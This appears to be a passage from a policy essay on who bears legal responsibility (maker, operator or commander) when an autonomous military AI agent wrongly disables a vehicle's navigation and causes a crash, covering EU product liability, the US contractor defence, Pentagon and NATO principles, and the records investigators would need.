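Suppose an agent mistakes a working navigation module for a compromised one and shuts it down, and the vehicle crashes. The maker, the operator and the commander could each have contributed. The maker may have let the agent act on messages that anybody could forge. The operator may have skipped an update that fixed the problem. The commander may have given the agent power over navigation despite a warning about false alarms.

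New European product-liability rules make it easier to hold the maker of a civilian agent liable. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and courts judging whether it was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but normally still has to show that a defect caused the harm. A maker could therefore be liable for something its agent learned in service.

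Makers of American military equipment have more protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence, like aircraft certification, is hard to apply to a learned policy, because if nobody can trace the agent's behaviour to a specification, it is hard to prove that the behaviour met one.

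Official policy holds people responsible for the use of AI in military operations. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive doesn't cover cyber agents, but the law of war still applies to people who use them in an armed conflict.

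It seems fair to hold a commander responsible for the powers they chose to give an agent and the risks they knew about, but much less fair to blame them for a flaw in training data they could not inspect. Always holding the nearest officer responsible also gives the maker less reason to find such flaws.

To assign responsibility, investigators must be able to reconstruct what happened. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, nearly 90 each, and argue that this makes accountability much harder to trace. A vehicle has far fewer agents, but investigators would still need to know which version of an agent was running, what it observed and who had authorised its powers. If the agent had changed its policy during the mission, they would also need a saved copy of the policy it was using when it made the decision.
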